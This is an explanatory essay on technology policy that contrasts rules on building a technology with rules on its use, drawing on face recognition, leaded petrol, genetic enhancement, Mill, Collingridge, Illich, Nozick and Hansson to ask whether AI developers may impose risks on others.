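# Deciding whether to build a technology, and deciding how it is used

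## Building a technology and using it are two decisions

Technology policy covers the laws, funding decisions and customs through which a society influences which technologies exist and how people use them. Most of it deals with the use of technologies that already exist, such as speed limits for cars and prescription rules for drugs. The decision to build a technology comes earlier and usually belongs to a much smaller group, such as a funding agency, a laboratory or a company's executives. Everyone else then chooses among what that group has built. In artificial intelligence (AI), the earlier decision is whether to train a model with a given ability.

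Development is the work of creating a technology, from directed research to a working prototype or trained model. Deployment means putting the finished technology to work, inside or outside the organisation that made it. Use is what a person or institution does with a technology that already exists.

### Face recognition, stage by stage

Software that matches a photograph of a face to a name is now common, but in 1964 it was still at the research stage. That year, the computer scientist Woodrow Bledsoe tried to match a suspect's photograph to a book of mugshots by measuring distances between facial features. He could process about 40 pictures an hour. According to *About Face* (Raji and Fried, 2021), a survey of 133 face datasets, an undisclosed intelligence agency paid for the work. At this stage, the scientist and the funder made all the decisions, few people other than those in the mugshot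 book had a stake in the result, and the agency could have ended the project by withholding funding. Public money was important again in the 1990s, when the US Department of Defense and a federal standards institute spent $6.5 million on a collection of 14,126 photographs of 1,199 people. Academic interest grew rapidly once researchers could request the collection.

Those people had at least sat for a photographer, but that changed at the next stage, training. In 2007 researchers released Labeled Faces in the Wild, a dataset of more than 13,000 images of faces gathered from the web, and many later datasets took pictures from sites such as Flickr and YouTube without asking the people in them. Facebook trained its DeepFace system, which appeared in 2014, on four million images from its users' profiles. DeepFace scored 97.35 percent on the Labeled Faces test, close to human performance. Engineers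 and managers at one company had decided to use the pictures of thousands of people who had joined a social network for other reasons.

Regulators can still make a company destroy a model it has trained. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the photo app company Everalbum had switched on face recognition by default for most users and kept the pictures of people who had closed their accounts. The settlement required the company to delete those pictures and the models it had built from its users' photos. But an order like this applies only to one company's copies and doesn't affect the published methods or anyone else's models.

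Internal deployment came next. In 2015 and 2016 Facebook developed an app that let employees point a phone at someone and learn the person's name. The company said the app worked only on employees and on friends of theirs who had opted in, according to Slashdot's *Facebook Built a Facial Recognition App That Let Employees Identify People*, which relayed a Business Insider report. Google's engineers had built a similar tool, and neither company released its version. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer of Facebook's parent company Meta, told an internal meeting in 2021 that wide access was "a debate we need to have with the public", according to *Facebook, Google have unreleased biometrics capabilities*, a summary of a New York Times report by the privacy association IAPP. A handful of executives controlled the decision at this stage and could reverse it by switching the tool off.

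Sometimes little separates internal deployment from release. In June 2026, WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* revealed dormant code in a companion app that people had downloaded more than 50 million times. If Meta had activated it, the glasses would have turned each face in view into a numerical "faceprint" and checked it against a database on the wearer's phone. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, confirmed that the code was there and reported that a researcher had made it detect a face by manually adding one to the database. Meta removed the code a day after the story and called the feature exploratory, according to Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026). Five years earlier, the company had promised to delete more than a billion faceprints, but it still knew how to make them.

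A much smaller firm, Clearview AI, released the technology to outsiders. It launched an app in 2017 that identifies strangers, and its database has grown to 30 billion photos scraped from social media without consent. In Harvard Gazette's *How facial-recognition app poses threat to privacy, civil liberties* (2023), the reporter Kashmir Hill called this "an ethical breakthrough, not a technological one", because Clearview did what Google and Facebook had been unwilling to do. One start-up thus made the decision for nearly everyone with a picture online. European regulators later fined Clearview, but by then imitators had appeared, and anyone could search for a face on PimEyes for $30 a month.

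Once a facial recognition system is built, a police officer or a subscriber decides how to use it, and the person in the picture has no say. Some uses are easy to defend, such as identifying Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine so that their families can have the bodies back, an example the law scholar Jonathan Zittrain raised with an audience. Others go badly. Raji and Fried report that in eight London trials between 2016 and 2018, 96 percent of the matches to criminal suspects were false. A city can order its police to stop using the technology, but the order can't undo the days someone has already spent under wrongful arrest, and it doesn't apply to other cities.

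### Rules on development and rules on use

A use rule limits what people may do with a technology that already exists. For example, several American cities have forbidden their own agencies to use face recognition, but companies can still improve it. A development rule is a law, treaty or norm that forbids, licenses or delays building a technology. Either kind of rule can be a ban, which has no end date, or a moratorium, which ends on a set date or when some condition is met.

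Governments and professions have several tools for influencing the development of a technology. The bluntest is criminal prohibition. Since 1990, for example, German law has made it a crime to clone a human embryo. A prohibition needs a precise definition of the forbidden act, which is rarely available in a new field. The legal scholar Edward Parson notes in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that researchers easily got round legislators' clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell work. He says AI is among the technologies with the same problem, because one name covers so many different activities.

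Licensing avoids some of this because an official reviews each project. British scientists may work on human embryos only with a licence from a dedicated authority. A state can also refuse to fund research. Since 1996 the US Congress has barred federal money for research that destroys human embryos, while leaving privately funded work legal.

Limits on inputs apply earlier, to the materials a developer needs. Since 2008, Illinois has required companies to get written consent before collecting a person's biometric data, and Meta paid $650 million to settle a suit under that law. For AI, the inputs include chips as well as data. Professional norms can work without a statute. For some years, a shared reluctance among large technology companies kept apps that identify people by their faces off the market. But such a norm binds only those who accept it, which is how Clearview was able to enter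 the market.

Acting early has practical advantages. Parson points out that research often depends on public money, and that researchers form small, closely connected networks in which a funding agency's decision influences even people it does not fund. Rules on use, by contrast, have to reach many scattered users, and enforcing them is more likely to intrude on personal liberty. Still, most law about technology regulates use, partly for reasons of political philosophy.

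### The harm principle and the liberal default

John Stuart Mill's harm principle, set out in *On Liberty* (1859), holds that society may compel a person, through legal penalties or the pressure of public opinion, only "to prevent harm to others". The person's own good is not a sufficient reason. Mill also protected dealings that affect other people, as long as those people give their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent". Harm to others can justify interference, but Mill did not think it always does. For example, he saw no reason for the law to step in when a merchant loses customers to a better competitor.

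Mill came closest to the question of building when writing about poisons. Mill wrote that the state could rightly prohibit the manufacture as well as the sale of poison if people bought it only to commit murder. But poisons have innocent uses, and a ban would also affect honest buyers, so Mill preferred warning labels and a register of purchasers. In present-day terms, Mill accepted a development rule for things whose only use is harm, and use rules for everything else.

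A common liberal default treats building a technology and using it as separate decisions. Inventors may build what they like, since a machine in a workshop injures nobody, and buyers may choose whether to buy it. If someone injures another person with it, the ordinary law deals with that person. The default presumes that innovation mostly does good. Parson thinks this is broadly correct, because people adopt new products willingly and even with enthusiasm, but adds that the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and to go to identifiable people, while the harms tend to be delayed, diffuse and collective. The default works best when one person harms another, and less well for a database that holds the faces of people who never chose to be in it.

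### The Collingridge dilemma

Even someone who accepts that society may restrict development has to know when to do it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why this is hard in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know what they will be while the technology can still be changed, and Collingridge argued that this is seldom possible. The book's best-known sentence, quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), begins, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive.

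Collingridge's example was the car. Its design would have been easy to change in 1908, but nobody could have predicted smog or the effects of leaded fuel. Decades later everyone could see the effects, but by then other technologies had grown up around the car, so changing it meant changing them too. Collingridge called this entrenchment. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, restates the argument in logical form. Either a technology is young and nobody knows what to change, or it is mature and too expensive to change, so control fails in both cases.

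Collingridge thought control was still possible and, since prediction fails, advised preferring "corrigible" decisions, whose mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to repair. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, add that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than Collingridge's remedies, such as keeping several technical options open and building many small units rather than a few huge ones. They also complain that discussions of responsible innovation tend to shift from which project to choose to how to carry out one already chosen.

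Croy objects that the remedy, corrigibility, costs money, and a developer who can predict nothing cannot tell how much to spend on it. Croy's better point is that the dilemma leaves out partial knowledge. The effects of an electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of a petrol car in 1908. Parson's review of some forty years of environmental and safety regulation supports this. When a new machine gives off a familiar pollutant, regulators can foresee the harm even if the machine is strange to them. They tend to start late and then catch up. The hard cases are when scientists discover a new mechanism of harm, as with the gases that thinned the ozone layer, or when the harm depends on how people behave once they have the technology. Face recognition seems to be the second kind.

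Leaded petrol, supposedly one of the car's unforeseeable problems, is an awkward example for the dilemma because a physiologist foresaw both the poisoning and the entrenchment in 1925. General Motors began promoting the additive, tetraethyl lead, in the early 1920s. In 1924 six workers died in a disaster at one plant, and 11 more died at General Motors and DuPont plants around the same time, according to The Conversation's *A century of tragedy*. The following April the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens", in a speech quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*. Sales continued after a federal hearing a month later, and the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021. In 1925 the government had no agreed way to act on a warning that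 the industry disputed.

### Precaution and permission

Two opposed defaults can guide such decisions. One is the precautionary principle, whose supporters hold that a credible threat of serious harm justifies action before the proof is complete. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental damage. Stronger versions of the principle put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the new activity. Supporters argue that a good technology is still good if it arrives late, whereas some damage is permanent, and that the party who expects to profit is best placed to pay for the tests. The standard example is lead in gasoline. A commentary in *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* attributes lowered intelligence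 in millions of children and premature deaths among adults to the additive, and blames the practice of distributing products widely before testing them properly.

"Permissionless innovation" is the opposite default. The phrase apparently comes from Vinton Cerf of Google, who credited the internet's economic success to light regulation. Adam Thierer of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, developed it into a doctrine. *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities* (Dotson 2015) quotes his definition, under which experiments with new technologies "should generally be permitted by default" unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow, and society can deal with other problems if they arise. The strongest argument for it is that delay also has victims, who are harder to see. Thierer has argued that excessive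 caution about nuclear power prolonged the burning of fossil fuels, and that opposition to genetically modified crops held up a vitamin-enriched rice for more than ten years.

Parson's figures give the nuclear argument some support. Pollution from coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 Americans in 2010. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 killed roughly 35 people in the short term and was projected to cause about 4,000 later cancer deaths. But Parson credits the industry's generally good record to strict, redundant safety controls, so nuclear power is weak evidence for innovating without permission. Dotson, a critic of that doctrine, objects on political grounds that it takes innovation out of democratic control and relies on the people affected being able to adapt.

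In their moderate forms, the two defaults are closer than their supporters suggest. Thierer would stop an invention given a compelling case of serious harm, and the Rio text covers only serious threats and cost-effective measures. The defaults differ when there is little evidence. If Collingridge was even partly right, that is usually the situation when someone decides whether to build a technology, so the choice of default largely determines the decision.

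Whoever picks the default makes a large decision on behalf of other people. Individual freedom to build, buy or refuse a technology may be enough to justify what follows, or some decisions to build may need the agreement of a wider group. Past bans and moratoria provide evidence on whether restrictions on development work as intended and what drawbacks they have. AI also raises the question of who could make such a decision, and by what procedure.

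## Does freedom to refuse a technology settle whether to build it?

A liberal who thinks that individual freedom is enough can put the case for building as a short argument:

1. Building a technology gives people an option they did not have before and takes none away.
2. Nobody has to take the new option.
3. So people who refuse it are no worse off than before, and people who take it expect to gain.
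4. An act that leaves nobody worse off wrongs nobody.
5. So building a technology wrongs nobody, and society has no ground for preventing it.

One argument for building a technology is that people are free to refuse it and ordinary law deals with misuse. The argument is attractive because it requires no opinion about the technology, so supporters and opponents can both accept it. The political philosopher John Rawls made a similar assumption about goods such as liberty. In a passage quoted in *Parental Responsibility, Autonomy and Genetic Enhancement* (Annegarn, 2014), he wrote that it is rational to want a larger share of them because nobody has to accept more than they wish, "nor does a person suffer from greater liberty".

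For a new board game the argument seems to work. For many other technologies the first and third premises are doubtful.

### What an unused option can cost

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued against the third premise in *Is more choice better than less?* (1982, reprinted 1988). He set aside easy cases, such as a cook adding a second piece of rotten meat to a menu, and focused on cases where the new option is a real one but people may still be worse off for having it.

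Prenatal testing burdens even parents who would never take the test. Before amniocentesis, a test on fluid from around the foetus, the parents of a child with Down's syndrome had had bad luck. Once doctors offered the test and the law allowed abortion, the same birth became something the parents had decided, even if they had refused to be tested. When a person knows of a choice, Dworkin wrote, "my failure to choose now counts against me". Students discussing the case with the philosopher Michael Green, in *Dworkin on Choice* (2013), added that other people will press the parents, in both directions, and that the easier it becomes to hold parents responsible for such a birth, the easier it is for society to stop helping them.

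J. David Velleman's *Against the Right to Die* argues that an offer can take something away even from a person who is free to refuse it. A guest invited to dinner can go or decline, but can no longer be absent without having declined, and so might sensibly accept while wishing the invitation had never come. Velleman feared that a general right to euthanasia would similarly leave very sick patients having to justify being alive. He compared it with duelling. In a culture obsessed with honour, a man who declines a challenge loses his standing, so fighting can be rational. If the law can really prevent duelling, he loses nothing by declining, and most of the reasons for fighting disappear. Velleman's objection is not paternalistic, because he assumed that patients never choose wrongly and attributed the harm to the offer itself.

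New options can also change old ones. Where nobody can divorce, marrying means promising to stay together for life. Once divorce is available, even a couple who would never use it can no longer make quite the same promise.

These cases show that the third premise isn't always true, but they show little more than that. Parents who want a prenatal test would be unlikely to give it up to spare other parents a painful decision, and Dworkin accepted that people may have a right to a choice despite the pressure it brings.

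### When refusing stops being practical

In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), the social critic Ivan Illich attacked the first premise, that a new technology takes nothing away. In an ordinary monopoly, one company dominates a market. If Coca-Cola sold the only soft drink in Nicaragua, a thirsty person there could still drink water. Illich used the term "radical monopoly" for cases where one type of product, whatever the brand, takes over a basic need and drives out the ways people used to meet it themselves.

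Illich's main example was the car. Highways cut through neighbourhoods and push places further apart, and people then need cars to cover the distance. By the time Illich wrote, cars had practically ruled out walking and cycling as ways of getting around Los Angeles, even for residents who had never bought a car.

The change can begin with voluntary purchases. When funeral homes opened in Mexico's large cities, they had trouble finding customers because families still knew how to bury their dead. In the 1960s the funeral homes gained control of new cemeteries and began selling packages that included the casket, the embalming and the church service. By the early 1970s legislators were making the undertaker's services compulsory. The first customers wanted help with a funeral, and probably none of them meant to end home burial.

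Illich observed that "many more people are against cars than are against driving them". Each driver correctly reasons that one more car adds almost nothing to the smog, and no driver feels less free while driving. Illich also thought that consumer protection could make the problem worse, because safer cars and wider roads make a city more dependent on driving.

Illich was a much less reliable guide to which technologies do more harm than good. The same book wrongly predicted that feeding the hungry would increase starvation by 1985. Losing the old option is also often no great loss. Few people in a city with piped water could go back to using a well, but few would want to. Illich admitted that nobody can define an intolerable monopoly in advance, and he wanted ordinary people to take part in "deciding what may not be produced". This was a call for development rules, but he didn't explain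 how people would recognise the danger in time.

The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that inventing or designing a device can settle an issue in a community. He compared innovations to "legislative acts" (quoted in the reading notes on jzhao.xyz) because both set up an order that lasts for generations. Face recognition is an example. Whether a stranger in a crowd may find out someone's name is a public question, and Clearview went a long way towards settling it without a vote when it built its app.

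One weakness of the comparison is that people must obey a law but can ignore a gadget. Thierer (2020), in *Humanism, Ethics, and Responsible Innovation*, gives the example of Google Glass, a pair of $1,500 smart glasses launched in 2013. Privacy advocates attacked them, critics called the wearers "Glassholes", and within two years Google had stopped selling them to consumers. Thierer allows that the price may also have mattered. The public's refusal worked for a while, but it ended only one product and left everyone free to try again. Meta, for example, later put dormant face-recognition code in its glasses app.

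### One hundred workers

Illich's remark about cars and driving is easier to assess with numbers. Suppose that 100 workers in the same trade can each use a new tool. Each worker who uses it gains 10 but leaves each of the other 99 worse off by 0.2, perhaps because customers come to expect faster work. These gains and losses are measured from each worker's position before the tool existed. (Physical danger to bystanders would raise the further problem of consent to risk.)

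| Other workers using the tool | Result for a worker who uses it | Result for a worker who refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 25 | 5 | −5 |
| 50 | 0 | −10 |
| 99 | −9.8 | −19.8 |

Each worker is better off by 10 using the tool than refusing it, whatever the others do. So all 100 workers use it, and each ends at 10 − (99 × 0.2) = −9.8. A worker who refuses while the other 99 use it ends at −19.8, not back at zero.

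Adoption looks like a success for quite a long time. With 50 users, each is still slightly better off than before the tool existed, at 0.2, and only workers who haven't adopted it are worse off.

A market researcher who visited this trade would find that everyone had adopted the tool and that each worker would pay up to 10 to keep it. But each would also pay up to 9.8 for nobody to have it, which their purchases could not reveal. If each worker's adoption made every other worker worse off by 0.05 instead of 0.2, everyone would still adopt the tool and be willing to pay up to 10 to keep it, but each would end up 5.05 better off than if nobody had it. Because workers behave the same way in both cases, their purchases show only what they prefer given what everyone else is doing. A vote before anyone built the tool could have shown whether they wanted it to exist, provided they could foresee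 the result.

A defender of the added-option argument can reply that losing to a competitor is different from being wronged. Mill's merchant had no claim to protection from a better competitor, and the same may be true of a worker whose colleagues speed up. No single user of the tool does anything wrong. But Mill left the merchant unprotected because open competition serves the general interest, and here the competition leaves every competitor worse off. If the faster work were worth more than 980 in total to customers, however, the tool would bring a net gain, and the dispute would be about compensating the workers.

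### Taxing use and protecting refusal

The liberal reply is to let people build the tool and regulate its use. Each user makes the other workers worse off by 19.8 in total. A tax of that amount would deter everyone who gains only 10, while a worker who gained 25, perhaps because of a disability, could pay the tax and still be better off. A ban on building the tool would eliminate that worker's gain, which is a good reason to prefer rules on use wherever they can work.

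But a rule against using the tool works only if someone can see who is using it. If 30 of the 100 workers use it secretly, each of them ends at 4.2, and each of the 70 who obey the rule ends at −6. Any worker who obeys could gain 10 by secretly using the tool too.

A government can also pass laws that keep the old option open. Laukyte (2023), in *Understanding Freedom in the Age of Machines*, discusses several from Europe. EU data protection law lets people object to significant decisions made about them by a machine alone. In some cases, Spanish law lets people deal with public bodies offline. France and several other countries have given employees a "right to disconnect", which lets them ignore work messages outside working hours. These rights have large gaps. The right to object to automated decisions does not apply if the person has explicitly consented, or if a human officially makes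 the decision with a machine's help. The right to disconnect does not cover freelancers. Laukyte concedes that the space free from digital interference is "a very small one".

The right to disconnect targets a problem much like the workers', since employees who ignore a message at night fall behind mainly when their colleagues answer. A right that individuals can waive probably won't solve this, because ambitious employees will waive it. A rule that stopped employers from sending the messages would work better, and it would still govern how the technology is used rather than whether it is built.

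A broader reply is that expanding choice is valuable enough that society should accept some bad cases. Schmidt (2025) makes this argument in response to Dworkin in *Do we have too much choice?* People's tastes change more than they expect, so they have reason to keep options open, and everyone can learn from other people's experiments in living. Dworkin's examples mostly show one person being worse off for a time, but more choice could still be better over whole lives and across societies. The psychological research also doesn't show that abundant choice generally makes people miserable, since a review of 50 studies found an average effect of almost zero. Schmidt also points out that in 1982, when Dworkin's article appeared, GDP per head in a typical northern European country was 40 to 45 percent lower than it is today, so anyone who said then that people had enough options would now look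 mistaken.

That is a serious warning to anyone who wants to stop a technology, because the options lost are mostly ones that nobody can list yet. But Schmidt's position does not support the first premise. He counts choice across the whole population and over whole lifetimes, and accepts that an option reduces other people's choice if it burdens them heavily. The choices that people on foot lost to the car therefore count against it. In *The Freedom of Future People*, Schmidt (2023) extends the concern to people not yet born, who can hardly refuse a technology that their grandparents built a city around.

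Liberals can also favour some technologies over others. An essay on the blog No Set Gauge points out that the effect of a right depends on the technology available. Letting everyone own vast computing power may be fine now, but it would be less acceptable if owners could run simulated minds and torture them. The author worries that AI will by default make it easier to pursue grand goals than to protect each person's freedom, and proposes speeding up technologies that help protect that freedom.

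Thierer, who defends permissionless innovation, argues that a compelling case against a technology would have to show harms that are highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic or directly threatening to life and limb. These criteria would cover a dangerous machine but could easily miss the workers' tool, which does its harm in increments of 0.2.

### Free inquiry and its limits

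A liberal may also want to protect the builder because research is a form of free thought. Mill defended free discussion because a suppressed opinion may be true, and even a false one forces people to understand why they believe what they do. Applied to science, this means officials should not decide which questions researchers may ask, especially since nobody knows in advance which answers will matter.

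The argument is strong for asking questions and publishing answers, but weaker for making things, because a government can restrict a dangerous virus or a very large computer without forbidding anyone to hold an opinion. However, publishing and making can be hard to separate, since a published method is sometimes most of what a builder needs, and software consists of text.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) that Mill's own values limit even the freedom to ask questions. Kitcher considered research into whether a disadvantaged group has less natural ability than others, in a society where many people already half believe it. Evidence that seems to support the belief would make the group worse off, while evidence against it would help the group little, because the prejudice would survive. People also tend to overrate evidence for what they already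 suspect, so even inconclusive results would do damage. Mill valued free inquiry because it helps people choose and pursue their own way of life. Kitcher concluded that this justification fails for research that predictably makes doing so harder for people who are already badly off, and that scientists have a moral duty not to do such research.

But Kitcher opposed a legal ban, because the public would conclude that the authorities were hiding an unwelcome truth. Critics can also object that the argument lets a society's prejudices determine what its scientists may study. Neither point applies strongly to building a dangerous device. A government that stops a laboratory from making a more contagious virus is not usually suppressing an opinion about anyone. So free inquiry is a good reason to write development rules narrowly, around materials, equipment and particular acts, rather than to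 have none.

### Parents, children and genetic enhancement

Genetic enhancement is a hard case for individual choice, because the person it affects most cannot yet choose. Annegarn defines it as changing an embryo's genes to give the future child traits that the parents regard as better. In "Liberal Eugenics" (1999), Nicholas Agar defended leaving the choice to parents. Under the old eugenics, governments decided who should have children. Agar would let parents follow their own idea of a good life, as long as they did not narrow the lives open to the child. Allen Buchanan and colleagues, in *From Chance to Choice* (2000), also gave parents wide freedom, within limits set by justice and by the child's interest in an open future. John Harris (2005) dismissed all the usual arguments for limiting reproductive technologies, on the grounds that none of them identifies a harm serious, probable or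 close enough to justify the loss of liberty.

Jürgen Habermas objected in *The Future of Human Nature* that people normally meet as equals by birth, and that a parent who designs a child ends that equality and the child can never restore it. Michael Sandel's objection was closer to Dworkin's. In a passage that Annegarn quotes, Sandel wrote that "the real problem is the explosion, not the erosion, of responsibility", because parents would have to answer for traits that people used to attribute to chance. *From Brute Luck to Option Luck?*, an article on prenatal diagnosis, calls the boundary between chance and choice "the spine of our conventional morality" in its abstract.

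Liberals have fair answers to both objections. Children don't consent to their native language or their school either, and nobody consents to the genes they get by chance. Parents also became responsible for preventing measles once there was a vaccine, but few people think it should have been withheld from them for that reason.

Parents who would refuse enhancement are harder for the liberal to answer. They would have to make a decision that no earlier parents faced, and justify it to relatives and perhaps to the child. They could no longer assume that the other children at school had their genes left to chance, as their own child did. Annegarn found almost nothing written about these parents and asked Agar, who didn't know of much either. Agar replied that society might spare them some harm by removing the choice, which could mean forbidding enhancement or requiring it. Requiring it is plausible,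 because Rawls thought that people choosing the principles of a just society would want "the best genetic endowment" for their descendants, so parents who refused could be pressured in the name of justice.

This matters more for some traits than others. Resistance to a disease is good for a child whatever other parents do, and if the disease is infectious, it protects the neighbours too. Extra height is worth having mainly when other people are shorter. If every couple paid for ten more centimetres, the children would be in the same height order as before, and a couple who refused would have the shortest child in the class. Parents would be in the same position as the 100 workers. Their individual choices are therefore a poor guide to whether extra height is worth developing, though they are a reasonable guide for disease resistance.

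Parents' selection of sons has already had collective results. Without interference, between 103 and 107 boys are born for every 100 girls. Since the early 1980s, parents have been able to learn a foetus's sex by ultrasound and abort girls. According to figures Annegarn takes from a study of China, the ratio rises furthest above this range where people prefer sons, have easy access to the technology and have small families. Each couple may get the son it wanted, but many of those sons will later look for wives in a generation with too few women.

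### When a use rule is enough

Laws against duelling did not require anyone to stop making pistols, and sports federations test athletes for steroids while factories continue to make the drugs for patients. Duelling and doping both put people under pressure to take part. The ethicist Thomas Murray has described an athlete's decision about drugs as "free choice under pressure", because athletes who stay clean may have to give up goals they have trained for over many years. A well-enforced rule on use can relieve that pressure, because an athlete who trusts the testing can refuse the drug without giving up a chance at the medal.

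Regulating how a technology is used is enough when the harm comes from what people do with it, and when the authorities can find the users and act before the damage is permanent. People must also be able to refuse the technology without losing too much. Cities can meet that condition for people who don't drive by keeping streets and shops accessible on foot. Rules on genetic enhancement could probably meet the other conditions for some time, since changing an embryo requires a clinic and a clinic can lose its licence. Scientists who have proposed moratoria on heritable gene editing have mostly sought to stop clinical use rather than laboratory research.

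Restricting how a technology is used can fail even when preventing its development isn't a reasonable alternative. Parents can use ultrasound for sex selection, but it also detects twins and sick foetuses, so no sensible government would have prevented its invention. A government can forbid doctors to reveal the sex, but the ban is hard to enforce because a doctor can reveal it with a nod.

Only a development rule can work if the technology does damage as soon as it exists, or if a few untraceable users could do irreversible harm. A company that publishes an AI model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model learned in training, can't get them back from everyone who has downloaded them. If one misuse of that model could be catastrophic, a fine afterwards is no protection, and the misuse has to be prevented before release, perhaps even before training. The losses that Dworkin and Velleman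 described are a milder case. A public offer causes them even if nobody accepts it, so a government may be able to avoid most of them by not making the offer.

A development rule is the only kind that could work, but it might still fail or do more harm than good. It takes the tool away from everyone, including the worker who would have gained 25. Whoever writes the rule has to judge the harm early, when Collingridge thought people were least able to. The rule also has to cover every developer capable of building the technology, because if one stays outside it, the others give up the benefits and the technology still gets built.

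## May developers impose risks on people who did not agree?

Each of the 100 workers was sure to lose from the new tool, but many objections to building a technology concern harm that may never happen. A laboratory that makes a virus more contagious may never have a leak, and a very capable AI model may never hurt anyone. Mill thought society could act against "a definite risk of damage" as well as against damage, but he did not say how large the risk had to be.

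People need a way to decide which risks they may impose on others before they know the outcome. A ban on everything that might injure someone else would rule out driving or heating a house with coal, and a rule that allowed any risk that happened to turn out well would come too late to protect anyone. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) gives the example of an engineer deciding whether to reinforce a bridge before a single heavy transport crosses it. Without reinforcement, the bridge has a 50 percent chance of collapsing. The engineer leaves it alone, and it holds. Anyone who judged acts only by their results would have to say that the engineer did the right thing, which few people would accept.

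### Nozick on forbidding and paying

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the best-known philosophical defence of libertarianism, supports the freedom to build less than developers might expect. Nozick pictured each person's rights as a boundary around them. He asked whether others should be forbidden to cross it, or may cross it if they pay compensation. Full compensation leaves the victim no worse off than if nobody had crossed the boundary.

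Nozick objected to letting people cross others' boundaries at will and pay compensation later. Some injuries may be beyond compensation. Paying later also lets the person who crosses keep the whole gain, when the victim might have bargained for a higher payment. People would also live in fear of being harmed. Someone who falls outside a house, breaks an arm and wins $2,000 in court may feel lucky, but someone who hears that a stranger might break their arm next month and then pay them $2,000 will spend the month afraid. Paying the victims would not compensate people who were frightened but never attacked.

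Requiring everyone's consent beforehand doesn't work either. Often nobody can tell who the victim will be, or finding and bargaining with every possible victim would cost more than the act is worth. Nozick was therefore willing to allow some acts without prior consent if the victims were compensated and the acts were valuable enough and did not spread fear.

It is hard to say which risks people may impose on others without violating their rights. One idea is to multiply the probability of a harm by its size and forbid any act for which the result exceeds some limit. But defenders of natural rights hold that stealing even a penny violates a right, so they have no minimum harm on which to base the limit. If a life is worth $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone has an expected cost of one cent, and a limit that low would stop most traffic. Nozick also noticed that people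 may not worry about any single risky act but reasonably fear a large number of them. Trains can endanger a passer-by as much as being forced to play Russian roulette with a gun that has enough empty chambers. Society permits the trains because they are useful, but Nozick could not say who would be entitled to make that judgment in a world without a government. Steigleder's *Risk and Rights* reports that later attempts to say which risks are compatible with people's rights have remained sketches.

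Nozick listed three policies for a risky act: forbid it, allow it if the person pays whoever is actually hurt, or allow it if the person pays everyone exposed. Paying everyone seemed the fairest but would take enormous bookkeeping. The legal philosopher Charles Fried had suggested a simpler arrangement, in which people let each other impose the normal risks of daily life because each gains the same freedom. Nozick objected that a child killed by one of those risks gains nothing from this arrangement.

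### Compensation when everyone might die

Compensation cannot benefit someone who has been killed. Nozick offered a partial solution. If the law promised a payment to each victim's estate, people could sell their claims to a company while they were still alive, and so get something in return for the risk. This might work for a factory that could kill a few of its neighbours, but it cannot work for a technology that could kill everyone, because no investor would buy a claim that becomes payable only when nobody is left to pay or collect it.

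The remaining option is to pay everyone in advance. Suppose each of the world's eight billion people would accept $10,000 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of death. The bill for a single project would be $80 trillion. Some people would refuse any sum, because the same event would also kill their children. An AI company that counted cheaper services and better medicine as payment would have to show that these leave each person no worse off, including people who get little of either. The company also does not know the probability of the harm it would be compensating people for.

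The remaining policy is to forbid the act. Nozick thought that people who forbid a risky activity for their own safety must sometimes compensate those they stop. In his view, someone with epilepsy who is forbidden to drive should get help paying for taxis, since driving is a normal part of life and that driver might never have hurt anyone. But neighbours who stop a manufacturer from using an efficient but dangerous process owe nothing for the lost profit. A company that is forbidden to train one especially dangerous model, but can sell everything else it makes, looks more like the manufacturer.

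A libertarian who believes in strong rights against harm will find it hard to defend building something that might well kill everyone. But Nozick never said how small a risk must be for imposing it to be permissible, so a developer who sincerely puts the danger at one in a billion could still count it among the ordinary risks of life.

### Hansson on exchanging risks fairly

Conventional risk analysts accept a risk if its total benefits are greater than its total expected harm. Hansson objects that they ignore who gets the benefits and who suffers the harm. The profits of a polluting factory, spread across Sweden, can outweigh the illnesses of the people who live beside it. In another of his examples, gas is leaking inside a chemical plant. A repairman could stop the leak but would have a 90 percent chance of dying. Letting the gas out would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1 percent chance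 of dying, which means ten expected deaths. Sending the repairman means only 0.9 expected deaths, but Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to send him.

Hansson presumes that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by other people, and asks when others may override it. Allowing only risks that benefit the person exposed would be too strict, because a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's car journey and could therefore stop all traffic. But if she is allowed to drive too, she and the stranger can accept each other's driving. The exchange can also be less direct. For example, she might breathe pollution from a local factory whose goods she never buys, and buy goods from a factory elsewhere that pollutes other people's air.

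Even a system that benefits everyone can be unfair. Hansson imagines a lower class that does all the dangerous work and ends up only slightly better off than it would be outside society. He therefore concludes that a person may be exposed to a risk only if the exposure is "part of an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her ...".

AI development probably does not meet this condition. A farmer without an internet connection bears the same risk of extinction as a shareholder in an AI company. Drivers endanger one another roughly equally, but the farmer imposes no comparable risk on the shareholder. A fair share of the income and new medicines from AI might compensate the farmer, if someone could be relied on to deliver it.

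Hansson also explains why a very large catastrophe is a special case. If seat belts are expected to save 100 lives a year in some region, they will actually save about 100, because chance evens out over many accidents. This gives governments a good reason to use expected deaths when they regulate cars. The same reason does not apply to a nuclear war or an ecological disaster that threatens human life, because there are not many such events for chance to even out over.

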